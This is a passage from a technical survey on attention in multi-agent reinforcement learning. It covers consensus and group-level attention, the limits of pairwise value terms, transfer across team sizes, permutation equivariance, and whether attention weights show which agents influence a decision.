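Zhao and colleagues also drop the turns, to get rid of the dependence on order. Their Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT) compresses all the observation embeddings into one vector, refines it through several decoder steps (by default, one per agent), and combines the results into a "consensus" vector c. Every agent then chooses at once, using its own embedding and c:

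π(a | o) = Π_i π_i(a_i | ô_i, c), where c = μ(o)

The encoder has no position markers, so the policy is permutation equivariant. Training treats the team as a single agent whose action has many parts, and applies PPO to the joint probability of those parts.

Zhao and colleagues tested CMAT on tasks in StarCraft, robot control and simulated football, and it scored higher than MAT, PMAT and MAPPO on most of them. Fine-tuned versions of CMAT scored best on all the tasks, but they started from an already trained CMAT, so the comparison favours them. CMAT did worse without its refinement steps.

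They argue that CMAT also avoids the failure in their two-action game, because a bad outcome counts against B only under the current c. But c is a fixed function of the observations, so a one-step game has only one c and the agents again choose independently. In the catch game, when each hunter catches a fifth of the time, raising either hunter's probability of catching lowers the expected reward, so the updates to c also make the hunters less likely to catch.

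The paper's theory shows this limit. It assumes that, given c, the team's value is a sum with one term per agent. If the sum is off by at most ε, acting on it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the catch game, every such sum is off by at least 8.5 somewhere, so even with γ = 0 the bound is at least 17, more than the 10 at stake. Drawing c at random could avoid the problem. If one value of c made both hunters catch and another made both move, neither would try to catch alone, and the team would learn to draw the first value more often. Zhao and colleagues leave this for future work because sampling c would add noise to training.

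## When is it not enough to consider agents two at a time?

Nearly every design so far handles agents in pairs. An attention score compares two embeddings, and a payoff in a coordination graph depends on two actions. But a third agent can change how one agent affects another. Suppose car 2 is trying to enter car 1's junction from the crossing road, but car 4 is blocking it. Car 1 can drive on because car 2 can't move. If x_2 = 1 when car 2 is trying to enter and x_4 = 1 when car 4 is blocking it, and both are 0 otherwise, car 1 should brake only when x_2(1 − x_4) = 1. This expression expands to x_2 − x_2 x_4, and its second term depends on both of the other cars.

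### What one attention layer can represent

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, worked out exactly which functions a single attention layer can compute. (Both also worked on STACCA.) They leave out the softmax, so the scores multiply the message vectors directly:

output_i = Σ_j (x_i^T C x_j) W x_j

Here C is the matrix that scores pairs, and W turns an embedding into a message vector. Suppose there are S kinds of agent, where a kind might be a combination of a position and an intended move. If the embeddings have S entries, the layer can compute any function of this form exactly, for all agents at once:

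output_i = Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) w(x_j)

The function f gives a number for each ordered pair of kinds, and w gives a vector for each kind. The proof uses an embedding for each kind with a 1 in that kind's position and 0 elsewhere. Then x_i^T C x_j is the entry of C for the kinds of agents i and j, so C is the table of f. Shorter embeddings can't do this for every f, because embeddings with d entries produce only tables of rank d or less, and some tables have rank S, such as one in which agents affect only their own kind.

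So one layer can compute any sum of pair effects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also prove that training reaches zero error on such functions if the examples are varied enough and free of noise. They tested this with 20 agents on a ring of 360 positions, where each agent's value was minus the number of other agents that would collide with it, a count that a softmax would lose. The trained layer's error was around 10^−7, and it stayed negligible with 2 to 40 agents.

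No sum of pair effects equals x_2(1 − x_4), but a network that processes such a sum can still compute it. If car 2 contributes x_2 and car 4 contributes −x_4, the sum is 1 when car 2 is entering and nothing blocks it, and 0 or −1 otherwise, so car 1 can brake whenever the sum is positive. The restriction to pairs therefore limits what a model can represent only when the sum itself is the final output, as it is for a coordination graph's value.

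Ustaomeroglu and Qu's extension, HyperAttention, scores three or more agents together. In its third-order form, the layer computes

output_i = Σ_(j≤k) f(x_i, x_j, x_k) w(x_j, x_k)

and the same kind of proof shows that it can represent any such f and w. Cars 1, 2 and 4 now have a joint entry in the table, so the layer can output x_2(1 − x_4) directly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own example is an agent that gains only when it is allied with two others who are not allied with each other. They tested HyperAttention only on predicting text, where a one-layer model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, fell from 62.3 to 51.3. Nobody should take that as evidence about teams of agents.

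### The parity game

A pairwise coordination graph adds up payoffs for pairs of agents and uses the sum, without further processing, as the team's value. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the sum of their choices is odd and 0 otherwise. Knowing two of the choices doesn't help predict the reward, because the third still decides it, so no set of pairwise payoffs can add up to this reward.

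Pairwise terms can't represent this game. Let Q(a_1, a_2, a_3) be any sum of terms that each depend on at most two agents' actions. Add up its values over the eight joint actions, with a plus sign if the actions have an even sum and a minus sign if they have an odd one. Each term omits at least one agent's action. Switching that action flips the sign but leaves the term unchanged, so the term's contributions cancel and the total is 0. The same signed sum of the real rewards is −4, because each of the four joint actions with an odd sum contributes −1.

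By the same calculation, the errors of any pairwise Q, with these signs, must add up to 4 or −4, so the average absolute error over the eight joint actions is at least 0.5. A constant Q of 0.5 achieves this minimum, and it is also the least-squares fit when all eight joint actions are equally common. A team that trains on random play would therefore learn the same value for every joint action.

*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to prove that some cooperative problems have an optimal value that no collection of pairwise terms can represent. Its example is a game with three or more agents, who are rewarded when their actions add up to an even number. The proof fixes the actions of all but three agents at 0 and takes the alternating sum over those three. The paper gives this sum as −2 when it should be 4, but the proof only needs it to be nonzero.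 Larger groups don't remove the problem in general. With four agents, terms that each cover three agents fail in the same way, because each term still leaves out one agent.

The theorem is about representing the value, though, and a team can choose well with a wrong value. Consider

Q = a_1 + a_2 + a_3 − 2(a_1 a_2 + a_1 a_3 + a_2 a_3)

This gives the right reward for seven of the eight joint actions. It gives (1, 1, 1) a value of −3 instead of 1, but the joint actions with the highest value still win. The agents don't need pairwise terms to win this game, since agent 1 can always choose 1 while the others always choose 0.

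### Attention between possible actions

Gupta and colleagues' method, Action-Graph Policies (AGP), puts the dependence in the policy instead of the value. It applies attention to possible actions rather than to agents. For every agent i and every action a available to it, a shared encoder computes an embedding from the agent's observation and that action:

x_(i,a) = φ(o_i, a)

Six agents with two actions each give 12 embeddings. Two layers of attention let all 12 exchange information, so the embedding for "agent 1 acts" can depend on the one for "agent 2 acts". The network then averages each agent's own action embeddings into a vector κ_i, its coordination context. All agents simultaneously choose their actions, each picking the one with the highest Q_i(o_i, κ_i, a).

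The embeddings represent actions that agents could take, and no agent finds out what another has chosen. The contexts are fixed functions of the observations, so the agents still choose separately once the observations are given, as in CMAT. Gupta and colleagues' proof that AGP can represent correlated random choices assumes that the attention layers can produce a shared random number, which the layers they describe can't do. AGP does allow more than independent policies, because each agent's choice can depend on what the others observe. In the catch game, the observations never change, so the hunters' contexts wouldn't either.

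The main experiment was a one-step game for six agents. Each agent receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the team earns 1 if only the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise. AGP succeeded 95.7% of the time, while the other methods ranged from 23.2% (QMIX) to 45.0% (Deep Coordination Graphs). In a version with an extra penalty when two agents with similar numbers both act, AGP still reached about 96%, but the others did worse than before.

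Gupta and colleagues compare these results with a limit of 32.9% for independent policies, which is the success rate when each agent acts only if its number is above 2/3, or one time in three. They suggest that chance effects explain the 45.0% for Deep Coordination Graphs. A better explanation is probably that its agents exchange messages before acting, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

The game is a good test of sharing information, but pairwise comparisons are enough to solve it. Each agent can compare its number with every other agent's, and it belongs to the top two if at most one is higher. Pairwise payoffs are enough too. Suppose agent i, whose number is u_i, has a utility of u_i + 3 for acting, and every pair that acts together has a payoff of −2. Two agents acting then give a total of 4 plus their numbers. A third agent would add its own number minus 1, which is never positive,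 so the best joint action is always for the top two agents to act. Deep Coordination Graphs could represent this solution, so the method's low score must come from learning or from max-plus.

When Gupta and colleagues removed the links between different agents' actions, AGP did no better than independent learners. That change also cut each agent off from the others' observations. None of the ablations shares observations without the action embeddings, so it is unclear from these experiments how much the action embeddings contribute. AGP also had the highest final return on all six particle tasks they tried, but shared observations may partly explain that too. In Speaker-Listener, for example, only the speaker observes the target, and the listener normally has to learn it from the speaker's signals. AGP puts the speaker's observation directly into the listener's context.

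### Groups in pathfinding

The best evidence for modelling agents in groups comes from multi-agent pathfinding. Each agent on a grid has a start and a goal, and at every step it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two agents may not occupy the same cell or swap cells. *Pairwise is Not Enough* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026) introduces HMAGAT, which replaces the pairwise attention layers of an earlier network, MAGAT, with layers that attend to groups. Both networks learn mainly by imitating a search algorithm, lacam3, not by reinforcement learning.

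Jain and colleagues use the term "attention dilution" to describe how many irrelevant agents lower the softmax weight on the few that matter. For example, extra cars cut the weight on the crossing car from 0.881 to 0.451.

HMAGAT's groups are directed: several agents send, and one receives. The network forms them from regions of the map, in a procedure that runs once per map:

- It gives some randomly chosen cells a colour each and spreads the colours by repeatedly averaging neighbouring cells.
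- It clusters the cells by their mixtures of colours, which divides the map into regions.
- It drops the smaller half of the regions and lets the remaining colours spread into the gaps, so a cell near a border can have several colours.

At each step, the agents within seven cells of a receiver form groups by the colour they stand on, and the receiver joins every group. An agent on a border cell can belong to several groups.

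Attention then works in two stages. Within group e, the receiver i scores each sender j, a softmax over the group turns the scores into weights α_ej, and the weighted sum gives the group a vector:

h_e = Σ_j α_ej (W_n x_j + W_e p_je)

Here p_je encodes the sender's position relative to the receiver. The receiver then scores the group vectors, and a second softmax, this time over the groups, gives the weights α_ie for its update:

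x_i′ = σ( W_R x_i + Σ_e α_ie W_h h_e )

Suppose the crossing car is in one group and all nine irrelevant cars are in another, with group scores of 2 and 0, ignoring the receiver's own place in the groups. The crossing car's group gets a weight of 0.881, however many cars join the other group. If the nine cars are split among three groups, each scoring 0, the weight falls to 7.389/10.389 = 0.711. If they share a group with the crossing car, they dilute its weight within that group. Jain and colleagues' argument that groups prevent dilution therefore depends on the irrelevant agents being grouped together, and on their group's score not rising as more of them are added.

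In HMAGAT, the receiver scores the group's combined vector, so one sender can alter another's effect. Unlike HyperAttention, HMAGAT does this without a function that takes three agents at once.

In the most direct comparison, Jain and colleagues changed only MAGAT's layers. This table gives the percentage of the most crowded test cases in which every agent reached its goal and the total travel time as a multiple of lacam3's.

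| Map | Success, pairs | Success, groups | Travel time, pairs | Travel time, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Warehouse | 2.3 | 39.8 | 2.12 | 1.78 |
| Dense Room | 66.4 | 75.0 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Dense Maze | 72.7 | 75.8 | 2.07 | 1.79 |
| Large game map | 100 | 100 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

In the warehouse, the groups raise the number of solved cases from three to 51 out of 128. They make little difference on large, open maps, which fits the idea that they help when agents are crowded together.

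The full HMAGAT adds training on cases where it does badly and a module that adjusts how randomly agents act. It solved 89.1% of the crowded warehouse cases, according to the paper's appendix (the main text says "75+%"). It has about one million parameters and was trained on 21,000 cases. MAPF-GPT, a transformer with 85 million parameters trained on 3.75 million cases, solved 4%, but it found slightly better routes in the room tests and the less crowded warehouse tests. The full HMAGAT solved 60.9% of the crowded room cases, fewer than the version with only the new layers.

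Jain and colleagues also tested directly for dilution. They placed agent 0 where its route crossed agent 2's, then added four agents beside agent 3, which was out of the way. With pairwise layers, agent 0's total weight on agent 3's group rose from 0.16 to 0.51, and its weight on agent 2 fell from 0.19 to 0.14. With group layers, the weight on agent 3's group fell from 0.38 to 0.31, and the weight on agent 2 rose from 0.49 to 0.56.

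In another test, agents 3 and 4 had mirror-image positions and goals relative to agent 0, but only agent 3 was likely to push another agent into agent 0's path. Jain and colleagues measured influence with Shapley values, which average the effect of including an agent over all combinations of the others. Agent 3 had 13.1% of the influence on agent 0 and agent 4 had 11.6% in the pairwise network, compared with 19.3% and 2.1% in the group network. This is one hand-made scene, but it clearly shows a group effect that the pairwise network mostly missed.

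The group layers change both the normalisation and the grouping. Jain and colleagues didn't test pairwise attention with only a fix for dilution, such as independent sigmoid weights, so some of the warehouse gain may not come from group effects.

### Depth as an alternative, and what groups cost

Stacked pairwise layers can also capture group effects. For example, a second round of TarMAC messages lets car 2 tell car 1 that car 4 is in its way, which may be part of why the second round helped so much on the hard traffic junction. Jain and colleagues agree that stacked layers can do this, as can wide embeddings followed by a capable network. But they argue that both remedies become inadequate as teams grow, because the network has to encode more agents and a fixed number of layers can only follow a limited number of steps of influence. Their pairwise baseline had three layers but solved only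 2.3% of the crowded warehouse cases.

Extra rounds of interaction don't always help, however. Hoshen found no gain from them in VAIN, even though one of its tasks was chess, where a third piece often determines what one piece can do to another. Either the extra rounds had little to add or the network failed to learn to use them.

A network needs much more computation if it considers every group larger than a pair. With 100 agents there are 9,900 ordered pairs, but 485,100 ways to choose a receiver and two senders. Payoff tables grow even faster. Eight agents with 13 actions each form 28 pairs with 169 payoffs per pair, or 4,732 in total, and 56 triples with 2,197 payoffs per triple, or 123,032 in total. Finding the best joint action also gets harder.

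Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduce the cost for HyperAttention by factoring the scores. A sum over all pairs of senders then splits into a product of two sums:

Σ_j Σ_k p_j q_k = (Σ_j p_j)(Σ_k q_k)

The computation now grows linearly with the number of agents, but the trick is exact only without a softmax. AGP requires a lot of computation for a different reason. Its attention runs over actions, so ten agents with ten actions each need 10,000 scores per head and layer, compared with 100 for attention over agents.

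HMAGAT uses the map to choose groups, so it doesn't have to list them all. Building the groups took about 8% of the network's running time in the warehouse. The results weren't very sensitive to the number of regions. When Jain and colleagues set the number of regions to 5%, 10% and 20% of the number of cells without retraining, success in the crowded warehouse was 82.0%, 89.1% and 93.0%. Location is useful for choosing groups in pathfinding because agents collide only with those nearby, but a map wouldn't help in a task like Rover-Tower.

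## Can one trained network handle teams of different sizes and orders?

Cars join and leave a road, and a StarCraft team shrinks as its units die, so a trained network often has to run on a team of a different size from the one it trained with. Attention makes this possible because the number of learned weights doesn't depend on the number of agents. If the embeddings, queries, keys and message vectors all have 128 numbers, a single-head layer learns three 128 × 128 matrices, or 49,152 weights. It computes 9 attention scores for 3 agents and 900 for 30, but none of these scores are learned weights. The layer also returns one vector per query, so every agent gets an output. Mean pooling can also handle any number of agents without changing the number of weights.

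This only guarantees that the computation will run. *ADAPT* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a StarCraft battle of three marines against three, where they won 98.75% of the time. With no further training, the same networks won 47.16% of battles of five against five. Networks trained on five against five won 98.13%, so the larger battle is not much harder.

When a team grows, the softmax weight on the one relevant agent falls, as it did from 0.881 to 0.451 when the road had nine irrelevant cars instead of one. The summaries that reach the later layers may also fall outside their training range. The best behaviour can change too, for instance if a larger team has to divide up the work.

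Studies also differ in whether they allow further training after the team changes. In their review of adaptable methods, Hu and colleagues distinguish success without further training (zero-shot) from success after fine-tuning or retraining. They also note that a method built for large teams may still assume that all agents have the same role or act synchronously.

### Reading an action from the unit it concerns

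In StarCraft, an agent has one attack action per enemy, so the number of outputs has to vary as well as the number of inputs. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *UPDeT*, solved this by reading each attack's value from the vector that represents its target. (Siyi Hu is the first author of both UPDeT and the review.)

UPDeT, the Universal Policy Decoupling Transformer, runs separately inside each agent and uses only what that agent observes. One shared layer turns every unit in view, including the agent itself, into an embedding, which the transformer literature calls a token. An extra token carries the agent's memory from the previous step. Two transformer layers then apply attention across the tokens, and the network reads off the action values:

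- The agent's own token gives the values of six basic actions: four moves, stopping and doing nothing.
- Each enemy's token gives the value of attacking that enemy.
- The network discards the teammates' tokens, because attention has already passed their information to the others.

With the same learned weights, an agent that sees every unit processes 6 unit tokens and outputs 9 action values in a three-against-three battle, and 11 tokens and 12 action values in a five-against-six battle. If two enemies swap places in the input list, their attack values swap too, as long as the tokens don't encode list position.

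In UPDeT, pairing actions with the matching tokens mattered more than using a transformer. When Hu and colleagues instead combined all the tokens into one vector and computed every action value from it, the model performed worse than an ordinary recurrent network. It also performed worse than the recurrent network when they scrambled the pairing, so that one enemy's token gave the value of attacking another. Attention could in principle have moved the information to the right token, so the scrambled version probably failed because it was hard to train.

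To test transfer, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained UPDeT on battles of three marines against three, then continued training on five against five and seven against seven. They also transferred it from seven to three. UPDeT converged in at least ten times fewer steps than a recurrent network transferred the same way, and 100 times fewer than UPDeT trained from scratch. The recurrent network had to start with untrained input and output layers at each new team size, which largely explains the tenfold gap. The tests were also limited to marines. Without fine-tuning, UPDeT won 39% of battles after moving from three marines to five, and 63% after moving from five to seven.

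### Training on random subgroups

UPDeT's agents can train with a plain sum of their values, which works for any team size. QMIX is harder to adapt because its mixing network has separate weights for each agent's Q_i. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2020) generates those weights with an attention layer. The layer outputs one row of weights per agent, so the number of rows always matches the team size. The method's attack actions are less flexible than UPDeT's. The agents' network has one output per numbered enemy tag, up to a fixed maximum, so it couldn't attack any enemies beyond that number.

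REFIL (Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Imagined Learning) adds a training task that encourages agents to ignore irrelevant units. The motivating example is a soccer breakaway, in which an attacker has only the goalkeeper left to beat. The situation is much the same in five-a-side and eleven-a-side soccer, but a network that always takes in every player may treat each case as new.

During training, the algorithm splits all the agents, enemies and other objects into two random groups for each episode. It computes two extra values for every agent i:

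- Q_i^in, with attention limited to the agent's own group
- Q_i^out, with attention limited to the other group

An object outside the permitted group gets a score of minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight, unlike that of an agent behind one of G2ANet's closed gates, is exactly zero. The mixing network combines the two values for every agent into a second estimate of the team's value. This estimate has the same training target as the ordinary one, and the total loss is

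L = (1 − λ) L_full + λ L_subgroups

with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. When the agents act, they use all the objects they can observe.

Small subgroups help because their arrangements recur across episodes. In a test game, eight agents start in six cells and belong to one of two teams, and each team has to gather in one cell. The eight agents have 6^8 × 2^8, or about 430 million, possible starts, but any two of them have only 6² × 2² = 144. An episode with a new overall arrangement will therefore contain many pair arrangements that appeared in training.

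Iqbal and colleagues also used the game to test the effect of telling the algorithm which agents matter. Splitting the agents by their true teams did not help significantly. Random groups did better, and random groups drawn from within the true teams did best. Repetition therefore seems to have contributed more than information about which agents were relevant, although that information also helped.

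On StarCraft battles with three to eight units a side, REFIL outperformed all the baselines in each of three settings. Mean pooling did poorly, even with about as many parameters as attention. Agents trained with subgroups alone (λ = 1) learned nothing significant, because they still had to act on their full observations. Adding subgroups made the results worse when a plain sum replaced the mixing network. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the value of a subgroup depends on what surrounds it, which the mixing network can take into account and a sum can't. The tests used the same range of team sizes as training, so they show that one network can learn several sizes together, but not how it would do with nine or more units.

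### What theory says about team size

A set transformer is a transformer without position markers, so it treats its inputs as a set. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers*, prove that learning with one need not get harder as the team grows. They study offline learning, in which an algorithm has n recorded steps and cannot collect more. If the set transformer estimates action values, the return of the learned policy falls short of the best possible by at most roughly

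(V_max √C / (1 − γ)) · √( [ m L² d² log(…) + log(K/δ) ] / n )

plus a term for value functions that the network cannot represent well. Here V_max is the largest possible return, and L, m and d are the network's depth, its width and the amount of input per agent. C measures how poorly the data cover the situations that the best policy would meet, K is roughly the number of distinct policies under consideration, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of agents, N, doesn't appear. The proof measures the complexity of the network by its weights, and a transformer has the same number of weights for any team.

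A second algorithm uses the transformer to predict every agent's next state. Its bound grows with √log N because each added agent adds a state to predict. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies this factor by at most √3 (about 1.7).

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agents must be interchangeable, so that relabelling them changes neither the reward nor the environment's dynamics. The recorded steps must be independent draws, the weights must have bounded size, the network must be able to nearly represent the functions it has to learn, and C must be finite. V_max can also grow in proportion to N if the reward is a sum over agents, and C can grow because the data must cover combinations of more agents' states. The theorem concerns learning with N agents from data about N agents, so it does not guarantee that a network trained with three agents will work with 30.

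Zhang and colleagues also compare attention with the *Deep Sets* form, θ(Σ_j ψ(x_j)). If θ and ψ each have a single hidden layer, approximating one attention layer can require a width that grows exponentially with d. Deeper networks might not need to be as wide. In offline tests on Cooperative Navigation with three agents, the set transformer did better than a *Deep Sets* network, and its lead was larger with 30 agents. Iqbal and Sha found that uniform weights worked as well as attention in a critic on another version of this task, so attention's advantage probably depends on team size and training method.

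### Transfer in 2026: ADAPT and ASALT

ADAPT represents each object with one vector, as UPDeT does, but trains a separate network for each agent using only that agent's experience. A recurrent layer updates each object's vector over time, and attention combines the vectors. Each object's output gives the values of acting on that object, and the average of the outputs gives the values of the agent's own movements.

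This raises a problem when the team grows. If three agents have learned three different networks, it isn't obvious which one a fifth agent should use. ADAPT runs all the trained networks for every agent at every step and picks one network's action by a ratio called FINE:

F = (highest Q-value now) / (highest Q-value at the start of the episode)

Suppose one network's predicted return has fallen from 20 at the start to 18 now, while another's has risen from 10 to 11. Their ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, so the agent takes the second network's action. Dividing by the starting value is meant to correct for networks that overestimate.

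Zhang and colleagues justify FINE by showing that F is high when little of the predicted return has been received. However, all the networks evaluate the same agent, so their past rewards are the same. If the formula held exactly and those rewards were positive, F would always be highest for the network with the highest starting prediction, even if that prediction was an overestimate. Any benefit must therefore come from real predictions departing from the formula.

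The table gives zero-shot win rates in per cent. OPT is another transformer-based method, and the UPDeT figures come from its 2021 paper.

| Marines per side, training → test | ADAPT with FINE | ADAPT with majority vote | UPDeT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 5 | 47.2 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 15.1 |
| 5 → 7 | 85.8 | 73.4 | 63.0 | 80.1 |

Transfer worked much better from five agents to seven than from three to five. This may be because the team grew by 40% in the first case and 67% in the second. Three agents may also encounter too narrow a range of situations in training to prepare them for larger teams.

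In a predator–prey game, one of ADAPT's three versions had the highest average win rate in nine of 12 zero-shot tests, and UPDeT or OPT did in the other three. Win rates often varied by 10 points or more between runs. Raw changes in win rate can also mislead. Agents trained with four predators and two prey won 83.2% of those games but 97.7% of games with eight predators and four prey, presumably because the larger game is easier.

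*ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, continues to train on the new team. It starts from source agents trained on another map and freezes their weights. An adapter uses attention to convert the new observation, which differs in size, into a vector of the length the source agents expect. The new agent takes the original observation, and the source agents' hidden layers feed into its own. A second adapter, a small transformer, does the same for the critics. The new agents and the adapters train together.

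This table compares ASALT with MAPPO trained from scratch. The step counts are the steps needed to reach 80% of the final reward.

| Source → target | Steps, ASALT | Steps, from scratch | Final win rate, ASALT | Final win rate, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 8 marines | 54,000 | 510,000 | 82% | 80% |
| 8 → 3 marines | 47,000 | 482,000 | 94% | 96% |
| 3 marines → 10 against 11 | 380,000 | 1,250,000 | 80% | 77% |
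| 3 marines → 8 against 9, mixed types | 2,850,000 | 5,840,000 | 72% | 66% |

ASALT learned faster than training from scratch in every case, but the final win rates were usually within a few points of each other. The speedup was smaller in time than in steps, partly because the source networks and adapters add computation. Training transferred from three marines to eight converged in 27 hours, compared with 49 from scratch. An attention adapter worked better than an ordinary fully connected one, especially when the new team was larger.

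Reusing old knowledge can also hurt performance. Akula and colleagues moved agents from a battle of 10 marines against 11 to the corridor map, which requires different tactics. LA-QTransformer, an earlier transfer method, needed 11.8 million steps and reached a 71% win rate. Training from scratch took 8.9 million steps and reached 89%. ASALT reached the same 89% in 2.9 million steps, perhaps because its new agent can learn to rely less on the source agents.

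### Telling identical agents apart

An attention layer without position markers handles any order as easily as any size. Let the rows of X be the agents' embeddings and let the matrix P reorder them. Reordering moves receivers and senders alike, so the scores QKᵀ become P QKᵀ Pᵀ. The softmax works along each row, so the weights A become PAPᵀ. The message vectors V become PV, and since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the output is

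PAPᵀ · PV = PAV

which is the old output in the new order.

This equivariance means agents with identical inputs get identical action probabilities. Suppose n robots stand at the same spot and each has to fetch a different one of n shelves. If they sample from the same probabilities, the chance that they pick n different shelves is at most n!/n^n, which is 50% for two robots, 22% for three and 9% for four. If each takes its most probable action, they all go to the same shelf.

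Learned ID embeddings can tell such robots apart, but if each embedding belongs to a slot in the list, an agent's behaviour depends on its slot. For example, suppose two agents have inputs 3 and 5, and the slots add 0 and 1. The network receives 3 for the first agent and 6 for the second. If the list is reversed, it receives 4 for the first agent and 5 for the second, even though the environment is the same. A policy like MAT can have this problem, and it also depends on the order in which agents choose actions.

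ID embeddings also make it hard to change the team's size, because a table of four learned embeddings has no entry for a fifth agent. The alternative is to run the same policy on every agent, which can reduce performance. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) copied one of a team's four learned policies to every agent. The copies earned 7.07% less reward than the comparison method with four agents, the original team size, and 3.60% less with five, so in that task the loss from copying did not grow when a fifth agent joined.

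### When all the agents do the same thing

In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Amit Thakur and Mukesh Singhal measured how much a transformer policy depends on the order in which agents are listed in its input. The policy used every agent's observation, along with ID and position embeddings, to choose all the agents' actions in Cooperative Navigation, where agents have to spread out over landmarks. Thakur and Singhal shuffled the list, ran the network and put its outputs back in the original order. With three agents, shuffling changed 49.8% of the agents' preferred actions.

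They then added a penalty to the training loss:

L_eq = ‖ P⁻¹ f(PX) − f(X) ‖²

Here f(X) is the network's outputs before the softmax. The penalty is zero if shuffling the list has no effect once the outputs are put back in order. But it is also zero if the network gives every agent the same outputs whatever the agents observe. The trained policies moved towards this solution, which Thakur and Singhal call action collapse.

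The three-agent figures below are averages over three training runs, and the four-agent figures come from a single run.

| Agents | Penalty weight | Return | Actions changed by shuffling | Steps on which all agents act alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | −34.67 | 49.8% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 0.01 | −41.75 | 19.6% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | −34.13 | 11.2% | 87.8% |
| 4 | none | −58.43 | 33.1% | 58.2% |
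| 4 | 0.00025 | −64.99 | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 0.0005 | −43.12 | 12.1% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 0.001 | −66.65 | 31.0% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 0.01 | −28.04 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.05 | −82.00 | 0% | 100% |

With three agents, a penalty weight of 0.01 cut the share of actions changed by shuffling from 49.8% to 19.6%, but it raised the share of steps on which all agents acted alike from 18.7% to 73.9%. Measuring only the effect of shuffling would have made the policy seem to improve. Thakur and Singhal also tried rewarding the agents for having different action probabilities, but at a penalty weight of 0.05 this lowered the share of steps with identical actions only from 87.8% to 82.6%.

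With four agents, the same weight of 0.01 caused full collapse, with every agent acting alike on every step. Yet this policy has the best return in the table, −28.04. According to the paper's text, the best return came from the weight of 0.0005, which had a return of −43.12. The other fully collapsed policy, at a weight of 0.05, has the worst return, so the returns are weak evidence about whether collapse hurts. The differences may be due to chance, since even with three agents, returns at a weight of 0.05 had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs.

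The four-agent run is also weak evidence for the paper's claim that larger teams need much smaller penalties. Agents acted alike more often at a penalty of 0.0005 than at 0.001, so collapse did not rise steadily with the penalty. The three-agent result is firmer because the increase in identical actions is large compared with the variation between runs.

Thakur and Singhal suggest building equivariance into the network to avoid the need for a strong penalty, but they didn't test this. Such a network can still give agents different actions whenever their observations differ. If agents have identical observations, giving each one a random number at the start of an episode could let them act differently. Each agent would keep its number when the list of agents changes, and a new agent could draw one too.

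## Do attention weights show which agents influence a decision?

Papers on multi-agent attention often plot the weights that each receiver gives to each sender and interpret them as showing who influences whom. This interpretation is appealing because the weights often look sensible even though nobody trains them to.

### What the maps seem to show

Das and colleagues make this claim most openly, listing interpretability among TarMAC's advantages because the weights let people inspect "which agent is communicating what message and to whom". In the hard version of the traffic junction task, cars received the most weight after crossing one junction and before reaching the next. They think this is where a car's observations best help others avoid collisions.

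The TarMAC paper compares the number of cars on the road with the number that receive an attention weight above 0.1. The rank correlation is 0.49, which the paper interprets as a sign that TarMAC adapts to team size. Some of that correlation may be automatic, since no more than three cars can pass the threshold when only three are on the road.

In MAAC, a rover's attention weights are concentrated on its partner tower, and Iqbal and Sha report that its weights on the other rovers were always near zero. In VAIN, a ball's weights are concentrated on the ball on a collision course with it. Hoshen found VAIN's chess attention maps hard to interpret, apart from a tendency to favour important and nearby pieces, although VAIN predicted chess moves better than any method it was compared with. This suggests that a network can make good use of weights that people can't interpret.

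*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to an expert, from faithful ones, which identify what the model uses. The rover and ball attention maps are plausible, but determining whether they are faithful requires a different kind of evidence.

### Why a weight is not an influence

A receiver multiplies each sender's message vector by the attention weight it gives that sender. Suppose car 1 gives car 2 a weight of 0.9 and car 3 a weight of 0.1. If car 2's message vector is zero and car 3's has length 10, car 2 contributes nothing despite its higher weight, and car 3 contributes a vector of length 1. Messages like car 2's are plausible, since CommNet's cars learned to send messages close to zero most of the time.

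Multiplying each weight by the length of its message vector corrects that error, but later layers may still discard the result. If car 3's vector is (10, 0) and the next layer uses only the second entry, car 3 also has no effect on the action.

Car 2 can affect the action even when its message is zero, because its key is included in the softmax. If car 2 left the road, car 3's weight would rise from 0.1 to 1, and car 1 would receive a vector of length 10 instead of 1.

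Information can also arrive through a third agent. Suppose that in the first communication round car 2 gives car 4 a weight of 0.8, and in the second round car 1 gives car 2 a weight of 0.9 and car 4 a weight of zero. Car 4's message may decide what car 1 does, yet the second round's weights don't link the two. Multiplying the weights along the path gives 0.72, which reveals the route but ignores how the network changed the message. TarMAC did best on the hard junction when its agents communicated for two rounds. Its agents also have a memory, so the weights at one step leave out everything they received earlier.

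The gap between attention weights and influence on a decision is wider in MAAC because the weights belong to the critic. They show that the partner tower's observation and action help to predict the rover's return. The rover's actor receives only the tower's signal, and it could ignore that signal without changing the critic's weights.

### The 2019 debate about language models

Language researchers have debated the same question. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with one attention layer to classify texts and answer questions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

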